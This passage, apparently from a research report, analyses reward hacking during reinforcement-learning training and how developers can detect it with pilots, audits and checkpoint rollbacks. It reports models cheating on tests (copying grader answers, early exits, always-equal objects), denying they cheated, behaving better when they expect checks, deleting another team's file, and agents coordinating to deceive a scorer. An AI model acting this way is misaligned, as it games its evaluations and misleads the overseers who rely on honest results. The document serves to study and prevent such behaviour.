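The rich-get-richer effect in plain policy gradient can also make reward hacking rarer. Training can raise the probability of an honest solution and lower that of a failure while having little direct effect on a rare exploit. In a toy model with only those three responses, a rare exploit's probability stays proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability of the honest solution. As q rises from 50% to 99%, an exploit that started at 0.1% falls to about 0.02%, even though it earns full reward whenever the policy uses it. But as q rises from 5% to 50%, the exploit's probability more than doubles. Longer training therefore helps in this way only if the exploit is still rare by the time the policy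 solves the task honestly in about half of its attempts.

### Changing the reward in the middle of a run

Beigi and colleagues tested what happens when an exploit suddenly stops earning reward. They copied their 14-billion-parameter coding model at about step 180, when its hack rate was 40% and rising, and continued training each copy with a different reward. They did not tell the model that the reward had changed.

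One copy was trained on the gold reward, which uses the complete test suite. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later reached 3%. The share of solutions that passed both the flawed and the complete tests recovered towards 49%. This is clear evidence that more training can reverse hacking when the exploit receives less reward than an honest solution.

The odds of a hack fell about tenfold in the first 20 steps, then only roughly halved over the next 60. Rare exploits are slow to remove for the same reason that they are slow to grow, which is that the model seldom samples them and so training has few chances to act on them.

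The team also kept asking the model to assess ready-made hacked solutions. Its joint score for recognising and explaining the hacks stayed near 0.73 throughout the gold training. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, the hack rate rose from 3% back to the 25% threshold in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

Beigi and colleagues consider the unchanged score consistent with the fast rebound. One interpretation is that the model had stopped cheating without forgetting how, but the remaining 3% exploit rate could also explain the speed. In the two-action model with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an exploit takes about seven times as long to reach 25% from a rate of 0.1% as from 3%. The measured difference was about 7.5 times, so the higher starting rate alone could account for the rebound if the original run started at around 0.1%.

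Another copy, trained on random rewards, could help separate these explanations. That training lowered its joint score from 0.74 to about 0.15 in 70 steps, while its rate of hack-like solutions stayed between 4% and 7%. If retained knowledge speeds up the rebound, this copy should relearn hacking more slowly than the one trained on the gold reward, despite starting from a higher rate. The team reports a rebound test only for the gold reward. Random rewards may also have damaged the model's general abilities, which would complicate the comparison.

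Partial repairs were much less effective. In three other copies, the researchers blocked two of the three known tricks. After 60 steps, the remaining trick appeared in 61% of rollouts when it was the always-equal object, 54% when it was the configuration file, and 49% when it was the early exit, all above the 40% total at the time of the repair. The model became better at explaining the remaining trick 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more. Longer training after an incomplete fix therefore gave the policy time to switch exploits.

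### Cheating when honest work gets harder

If skill at honest work makes models cheat less, they should cheat more on tasks where honest work is difficult. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares standard and hard versions of the same tasks, which include searching logs and building data pipelines. The hard versions have more data, misleading files, tighter time limits and additional hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. In one standard task, finding records in a 50-megabyte log honestly takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grader data and copied the answers in two calls.

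All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Hard rate divided by standard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.5 |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 1.6 |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically significant on their own, but the pattern across all the models is significant. Kunvar Thaman, who created the benchmark, interprets this pattern as a complexity threshold below which safety training suppresses cheating. The data cover only two levels of difficulty, so they can't show whether cheating increases at a threshold or gradually.

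Longer sessions could also explain part of the pattern. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones, so a model that cheated at a constant rate per call would cheat about 1.9 times as often on the hard tasks. Cheating rose by factors of 1.6 to 1.9 in the five models that the benchmark classes as mainly trained by reinforcement learning, so longer sessions alone could account for their increase. It rose by much more in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so difficulty does seem to make those two models more likely to cheat on each call.

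Still, skill at the tasks explains little of the variation in cheating between models. On the standard tasks, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same success rate, 87.9% and 88.5%, but o3 cheated in 11.8% of cases and Opus in none.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open models with versions of the same models after reasoning training. In every pair, the trained version exploited the tests more often, with a relative increase of between 32% and 170%. Averaged over the models, the exploit rate rose 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of this increase came from greater skill, because the original models had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

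In most of the settings, more skill can't raise the reward for honest work to the level of the exploit's, so these results are weaker evidence against the optimistic argument than they seem. In one setting, the model has to summarise several articles, and one of the files is empty. The grader checks only that each answer exists and has the right format, so a made-up summary passes. In the coding settings, one test expects a wrong output, so a correct program can't pass every test. The study is better evidence of what reasoning training does when honest work earns less reward than cheating, and in all four pairs, that training made cheating more common.

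Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also report that a larger reasoning budget weakly increases exploitation. Although their abstract calls this an "RL reasoning budget", the experiment varied how long finished models could think before answering, not how long they trained. All six models cheated more at high effort than at low effort. However, the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model cheated less in at least one setting. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning. The researchers leave the question of how exploitation changes over a training run to future work.

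### The newest models cheat far less

In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published independent measurements of cheating by 20 recent models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each model, acting as an agent, cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

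| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven best-ranked models are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between them and the worst models is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

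The ranking compares developers more than it tracks any one developer over time. The clearest sign of a decline is the drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models also did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash models are smaller and cheaper, so age isn't the only difference.

Tests from a few months earlier showed no such decline. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, which gave five models a set of cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of 475 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, differences small enough to be chance. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five would not admit to cheating when asked. These rates aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's,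 because the tasks and definitions of cheating differ, but they suggest that any large improvement at OpenAI came with the models after GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why did the rates fall?

Training length alone is a poor explanation for the drop. None of these tests followed a model through training, and the developers haven't published how many reinforcement learning steps each model had. If the newer models trained for longer, their lower rates show that long training doesn't have to end in frequent cheating, but not that the extra steps reduced it.

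Better training environments probably contributed. Anthropic repaired or reviewed its production environments in spring 2026, which would have removed many exploits that earlier models could learn from. Outsiders can't easily judge how large the effect could be. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, stricter checks and less access to grader files cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success. But those changes made cheating harder in the test itself, whereas Gray Swan's scenarios still allow it. A model that does well in Gray Swan's scenarios must have learned something that carries over to flaws it has never seen, or at least must not have learned to look for such flaws.

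Alignment training could produce that kind of restraint more directly. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In the company's simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The UK institute also concluded that cheating depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, and not on capability alone. The comparison between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 supports this conclusion.

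A less reassuring possibility is that the newer models cheat less when they expect someone to check. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its tests can show, and o3 had already come to reason more about its graders during training. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three prompts. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5% under one that listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

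A model that guesses it is being tested for honesty might behave as though it had received such a warning. But warnings affected models differently. Under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, four cheated more than before, and the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. Expecting a check could therefore change both how a model cheats and how often.

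Real use would be a better test, but the record there is mixed. In OpenAI's simulation, which used tasks from actual work, reward hacking fell by half. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive its scorer, as Faisal recounts. They also attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident predates the release of the models at the top of Gray Swan's ranking, but it involved large groups of agents under pressure to solve hard problems. Ordinary tasks with a single agent might not reveal the same behaviour.

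Alignment training and repaired environments seem the most likely causes of the decline. Developers introduced them together, so their separate effects are unknown. Training two copies of a model for the same number of steps, one with the repairs and one with the alignment training, would separate these effects. Testing both copies at several checkpoints would show whether their rates of reward hacking keep falling or rise again.

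### When more steps help and when they hurt

A long run usually contains some tasks on which cheating earns more reward than honest work and others on which it doesn't. Suppose an exploit works 70% of the time on every task in a pool, while honest attempts succeed 95% of the time on 600 of the tasks but only 20% of the time on the other 400. Cheating then succeeds 25 percentage points less often than honest work on the first group and 50 points more often on the second. If the policy has a single tendency to cheat that applies equally to every task, and every task influences that tendency equally, cheating has an average advantage of 5 points and the exploit grows.

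Now suppose training raises honest success on the hard tasks from 20% to 40%. The exploit's average advantage over honest work becomes −3 points, and the exploit starts to decline. More steps helped because the policy was still learning to solve the hard tasks and the exploit was unreliable. If honest success had stayed at 20%, or if the exploit had worked every time, more steps would have made cheating more common. Filtering out solved tasks would also have favored the exploit, because it removes the tasks on which the exploit does worse than honest work.

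Reliable verification makes the favourable case much more likely, as the rubric experiments with a strong judge suggest.

However, a capable model may learn to work honestly on tasks it can solve and cheat on the rest. If its hack rate fell from 10% to 1% on 900 easy tasks and rose from 10% to 60% on 100 hard ones, the overall rate would drop from 10% to 6.9%. The developers would see hacking become rarer during the run, then jump when they gave the model harder tasks.

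## How should pilot runs and checkpoint audits be designed to catch late exploits?

A pilot should test the reward under the conditions expected at the end of the full run, because late exploits depend on them. By then the policy has more skills, it no longer learns anything from most of the tasks it can solve honestly, and the run has produced far more rollouts than any pilot. Developers can approximate the first two conditions with fairly little compute. They can't reproduce the third, so they also need to audit checkpoints during the full run and be ready to return to an earlier one.

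### Check the verifier before training

Testing the verifiers takes the fewest resources of any step and requires no training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations of known quality, ranging from accurate to padded and irrelevant, and scored them with each of their verifiers. They then calculated the selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. An error of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

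The verifier that checked only the final decision had a selection error of 0.504. The verifier that ignored superfluous features had an error of 0.208 and scored padded explanations too highly, and the policy later learned to pad its explanations. The test needed only 60 sample requests. Developers of a coding verifier could run a similar test with empty files, wrong solutions and known tricks.

A low selection error doesn't guarantee a sound verifier. One of the team's verifiers used an outdated set of access rules with one rule missing. Its selection error was only 0.042, but it gave the wrong decision on 10% of all possible requests. The team could measure this only because it had the correct rules.

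### Make the pilot resemble the end of the run

A pilot that starts from the same checkpoint as the full run may miss exploits that depend on skills the policy learns later. Developers can instead start pilots from the final checkpoint of an earlier run in the same model family, or from a copy of the policy taken partway through the main run. For example, copying INTELLECT-3's policy at step 300 and training the copy for 100 steps with 512 rollouts per step would have added about 2% to the run's rollouts.

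The pilot should also leave out tasks that the policy already solves. In the earlier example of a 1,000-task pool, exploitable tasks supply 4% of the mixed groups when the policy succeeds in half of its attempts at the solvable tasks. Removing the solvable tasks would raise that share to 100%. Developers should use the gold reward to decide which tasks are solved, or they may remove tasks whose tests the policy is exploiting. Making 8 attempts at each of 3,200 tasks takes 25,600 rollouts, but developers may be able to identify the solved tasks from an earlier run's logs instead.

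Exploits appear sooner when training tasks are harder. Wong and colleagues trained the same model on three equally large sets of programming problems, which it could initially solve 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Hacking began about 70 steps later on the easiest set than on the hardest, and in fewer runs. Finished models also tend to hack more on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two other puzzles at five levels of difficulty, and for most models and puzzles the hack rate rose with each level. Two Claude models in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated only on the hard tasks, so an audit of standard tasks alone would have missed their cheating.

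Using more rollouts per task gives a rare exploit more chances to appear. If the policy uses an exploit in 0.1% of its attempts at a task, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of including it, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Deng and colleagues found that larger groups led to hacking in fewer steps.

For a fixed number of rollouts, using larger groups (more rollouts per task) means covering fewer tasks. A pilot of 51,200 rollouts can cover 3,200 tasks with 16 rollouts each or 800 tasks with 64. If a flaw affects one task in 1,000, the chance of including at least one affected task is 96% with 3,200 tasks but only 55% with 800. A reasonable compromise is to sample many tasks without training, then train with large groups on those that look suspicious.

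A pilot designed this way is harsher than the full run, so it may produce exploits that the full run would never learn. Such an exploit still exposes a real flaw that is worth repairing, but it doesn't mean the full run would have been ruined.

Other ways of speeding up a pilot are riskier. Developers could prompt or fine-tune the model to cheat, but Wong and colleagues warn that this may change how well the results carry over to other environments. Developers could also raise the learning rate, but when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in the same coding environment for *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, training became unstable within 40 steps.

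### Repeat the pilot, and don't stop too soon

Runs with identical settings but different random seeds can end very differently. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier account of Wong's coding environment, compares ways of preventing hacking, with three seeds for each. Most runs either avoided hacking or ended with the model hacking on 40–60% of test problems, and a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion. Wong and colleagues' later study used ten seeds per setting.

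The number of seeds a pilot needs depends on how often the exploit emerges. If it would emerge in 60% of runs, there is only a 6% chance that it appears in none of three runs. If it would emerge in 20%, three runs would miss it about half the time, and developers would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In the earlier study, a 200-step run of a 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours on four H200 processors, so 14 runs would use about 170 GPU-hours. For a much larger model, developers may only be able to repeat the pilot on a smaller version, which may lack some of the skills the exploit requires.

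It is harder to say how long each pilot should last. In the rubric experiments by Wang and colleagues, no hacking occurred in the first 60 steps, but data from those steps held a clue about when it would begin. For each planted feature, the team divided the odds of finding it in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one.

| Planted exploit | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset |
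|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instruction-following | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Self-praise, medical questions | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Fixed format, instruction-following | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Particular words, medical questions | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Warm phrases, medical questions | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Particular words, instruction-following | 1.09 | Step 116 |

A ratio below 1 means that good answers contain the feature less often than bad ones, so rewarding good answers initially discourages the feature. If developers suspect that a judge favours some feature, they can calculate this ratio from a short pilot and extend the pilot if the ratio is well below 1. Six exploits are too few to set a precise cutoff. If reference runs or examples of the exploit exist, SimHack or importance sampling may also help developers choose the pilot's length.

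A pilot should continue after attempts to cheat die down, because they may return in a more effective form, as in Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). Developers can recognise such a lull if they log failed attempts as well as successful hacks.

### How many rollouts does an audit need?

During the full run, developers should regularly test the current checkpoint on a fixed set of tasks, using a verifier that plays no part in training. The sample size follows from the same calculation as the upper limit of about 3/n after n clean rollouts. To have a 95% chance of including at least one hack when the hack rate is h, an audit needs n rollouts, where

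n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h) ≈ 3/h

Detecting a 1% hack rate requires about 300 rollouts, and detecting a 0.1% rate requires about 3,000. The rollouts should come from many different tasks, since repeated attempts at one task provide little information about the others.

The formula assumes a perfect detector. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 labelled responses. For the four strongest models that could be tested on all the data, the share of hacks caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on long sessions with tools than on the rest. These sessions also differed in other ways, so tool use may not explain the whole drop. The table uses illustrative detection rates to show how a drop of this size would change the required sample size.

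| True hack rate | Detector catches every hack | Catches 90% | Catches 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 330 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,300 | 4,600 |

False alarms are a bigger problem. The two most accurate detectors flagged 2.2% and 3.5% of responses that contained no hack. At the 2.2% rate, an audit of 3,000 rollouts with a 0.1% hack rate would flag about 66 rollouts by mistake, along with 3 real hacks. A person could read all 69 transcripts in a day or two.

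Simply counting flags would take far more rollouts. Suppose developers know that the detector's false-alarm rate is 2.2% and want a 95% chance of noticing an increase, with a 5% risk of wrongly concluding there is one. Even if the detector catches every hack, they would need about 2,900 rollouts to notice a 1% hack rate and about 250,000 to notice a 0.1% rate.

These audits are practical if people read only the flagged rollouts. Senghaas and colleagues ran INTELLECT-3's benchmarks every 15 steps, or about 40 times. Adding a 300-rollout audit each time would have increased the run's total rollouts by 0.5%, and a 3,000-rollout audit by about 5%. If the hack rate stays at 0.1%, one 300-rollout audit has a 26% chance of including a hack, and ten together have a 95% chance.

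The held-out verifier only needs to score rollouts that passed the training verifier, because a rollout that failed didn't successfully exploit it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes a procedure that would also suit language models. At each checkpoint, developers give the passing rollouts to a panel of other verifiers and report the share that the panel rejects. If 40% of rollouts pass and 1% are hacks, the panel needs to score only about 120 of the 300.

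### What to plot and what to read

The most useful plot shows the proxy reward and the gold reward on the same fixed tasks. If developers took the tasks from the current training batch, changes in task difficulty would move both curves. The fixed set should include tasks that have left the training pool, since some may have left because the policy learned to exploit them every time.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026) instead plots progress on a held-out objective against progress on the training reward. Runs whose gains transfer fully follow the diagonal, and runs that improve faster on the training reward fall below it. Two models trained with only four rollouts per task fell well below it. Developers can use this plot without guessing how fast either reward should rise. However, a model that has memorised its training tasks would also fall below the diagonal, so developers still need a second verifier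 to tell memorisation from an exploit.

Developers should also record, from the first step, the share of groups in which every rollout earns the same reward, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends. This takes almost no extra computation because the trainer already has the rewards. An increase shows that fewer tasks are influencing training and that the remaining ones deserve a closer look, though it doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the reward. Developers should count all-pass and all-fail groups separately. A task that goes from failing every time to passing every time within a few visits is a good place to look for an exploit.

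When developers read individual rollouts, groups with very few passes are a good place to start, because a hack receives the strongest reinforcement when few other rollouts pass. In the version of GRPO that Li and colleagues used, a lone passing rollout in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.75, while each of 15 passing rollouts gets only 0.25. In three LeetCode runs, the team checked the groups with the fewest passes first. During the first five steps, 55–63% of the passing solutions they checked were hacks, compared with 44–46% when they checked groups in random order. This search finds more hacks per rollout, but developers still need a random sample to estimate the overall hack rate.

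Groups with no successes, suspicious passes, and nearly identical code changes that received different grades are also worth investigating. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes judges that examined all three. Different grades for almost the same code suggest that the tests depend on a detail missing from the task description.

Tasks with no honest solution make especially clear tests, because any pass must be an exploit or a grading error. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in its cybersecurity incidents. It has since added a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the permitted scope. Such tasks measure how a policy behaves when it can't succeed honestly, so they don't estimate its hack rate on ordinary tasks. They should stay out of training, where only cheating would earn reward.

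Most of these checks work best on exploits that someone has already imagined. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* simulated audits that could recognise only some of the possible hacks. Hacking was less common at the end of training when the audits could recognise a larger share of them, but exploits that the audits cannot recognise can keep growing.

Wang and colleagues tried a more open-ended approach, in which an AI agent compares early and late rollouts, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, and measures how common it is. The agent wasn't told which features the judge favoured, but it found the exploit in all six runs. Monitors that judged each step separately missed it in three. But all six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a clean run.

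If developers add any of these detectors to the reward, the policy may learn to fool it too, so they should use at least one only for auditing.

### Stop, find the onset, and go back

Developers should choose the alarm threshold before the run begins, when stopping would not yet delay a release. They should also decide who can dismiss an alarm. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, and the company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

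After an alarm, developers should first find out when the behaviour started. They can run their current detector on the saved checkpoint halfway through the run, then keep halving the range that could contain the onset. With 32 checkpoints, this takes about five audits. Because hacking can subside and return, they should also check a few checkpoints from before the apparent onset.

The last checkpoint below the alarm threshold is usually too late. In the earlier example, where the hack rate grows from 0.01% to 50% in 200 steps, the rate reaches 1% at about step 180. At step 150 it is about 0.16%, or 16 times its starting level. An audit of 300 rollouts from step 150 would find no hacks 62% of the time, but an audit of 3,000 would almost certainly find some. Candidate checkpoints therefore need the larger audit, and developers should compare their hack rates with the model's baseline rate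 instead of the alarm threshold.

Estimates of when an exploit begins are also imprecise. Wang and colleagues' agent was off by 20 steps on average, and its worst estimate was 82 steps late. A late estimate is more dangerous than an early one, because developers might resume from a checkpoint where the model has already learned the exploit.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint wastes more compute. At INTELLECT-3's pace, each discarded step wastes about 200 GPU-hours, so going back 50 more steps wastes about 10,000. At the same pace, discarding three days of training, as Anthropic did in its Mythos Preview run, would waste about 35,000. Saving checkpoints frequently lets developers resume just before the exploit's onset, but they still lose the training done since then.

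Developers who return to an earlier checkpoint also need to decide whether to remove only the behaviour or also the knowledge behind it. In the coding run by Beigi and colleagues, sustained hacking began at step 164, but the model could explain how the exploits worked by step 103. Returning to step 130 would undo most of the hacking but keep that knowledge. An earlier checkpoint, such as step 90, might remove much of the knowledge too, but using it would discard another 40 steps of training, and later training on honest code could teach theknowledge again.

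### Why repairing and carrying on may not be enough

An alternative that takes less compute is to fix the environment and continue from the current checkpoint. This can stop an exploit from earning reward, but it can leave the policy able to use it. When Beigi and colleagues blocked all three known tricks, the model's score for recognising and explaining hacks ended at 0.73, close to the 0.78 in a copy that still earned reward for hacking. Retained knowledge may also partly explain why hacking returned so quickly in the copy that was switched back to the flawed reward after training on the gold reward. Beigi and colleagues didn't test whether returning to an earlier checkpoint would have prevented this.

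Hacking can also continue if caught hacks only lose their reward. Li and colleagues resumed training from a LeetCode checkpoint where about a quarter of rollouts were hacks. A stronger verifier checked every passing solution, and each hack received the same reward as an ordinary failure. In steps 31 to 40, hacks still made up 21%, 1% and 8% of rollouts in the three runs. If all the passing rollouts in a group are hacks, every rollout in the group gets the same reward, so the group contributes nothing to the update and doesn't discourage hacking.

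Giving hacks a lower reward than failures solved this problem. If a pass earns a and a failure earns b, the team gave each hack

penalised reward = 2b − a

Here a was 3.5 and b was 0.5, so a hack earned −2.5. In a group that contains only hacks and failures, this exactly reverses the advantages. Successful hacking disappeared in all three runs when every pass was checked. The team tested only flaws for which a reliable, stronger verifier existed. Such a large penalty would be harmful if the verifier often mistook honest work for hacking.

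A repair that seems to work can fail later. When Li and colleagues checked only a tenth of the passing solutions and used a heavier penalty, the hack rate fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20. By steps 36 to 40 it was back up to 10.2%, and within ten steps of a further run it reached 44.9%. After a repair, developers should keep auditing for at least as long as the exploit took to emerge.

Whichever checkpoint developers use, the repair has to address the method behind the exploit as well as the example that exposed it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated institutions that added a rule each time a model found a loophole. Loopholes kept accumulating over 100 rounds, partly because many new rules banned one form of an exploit and left its mechanism intact. Banning the text "sys.exit" in a coding environment would be a similar mistake. Beam's developers instead ran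 the tests in a separate environment, so changes the policy made to its own workspace could not directly affect the grader.

After repairing a flawed environment, developers should keep a copy of the original for testing only. If the policy immediately cheats in that copy, the repair has only changed which exploits work in training, not the policy's tendency to cheat.
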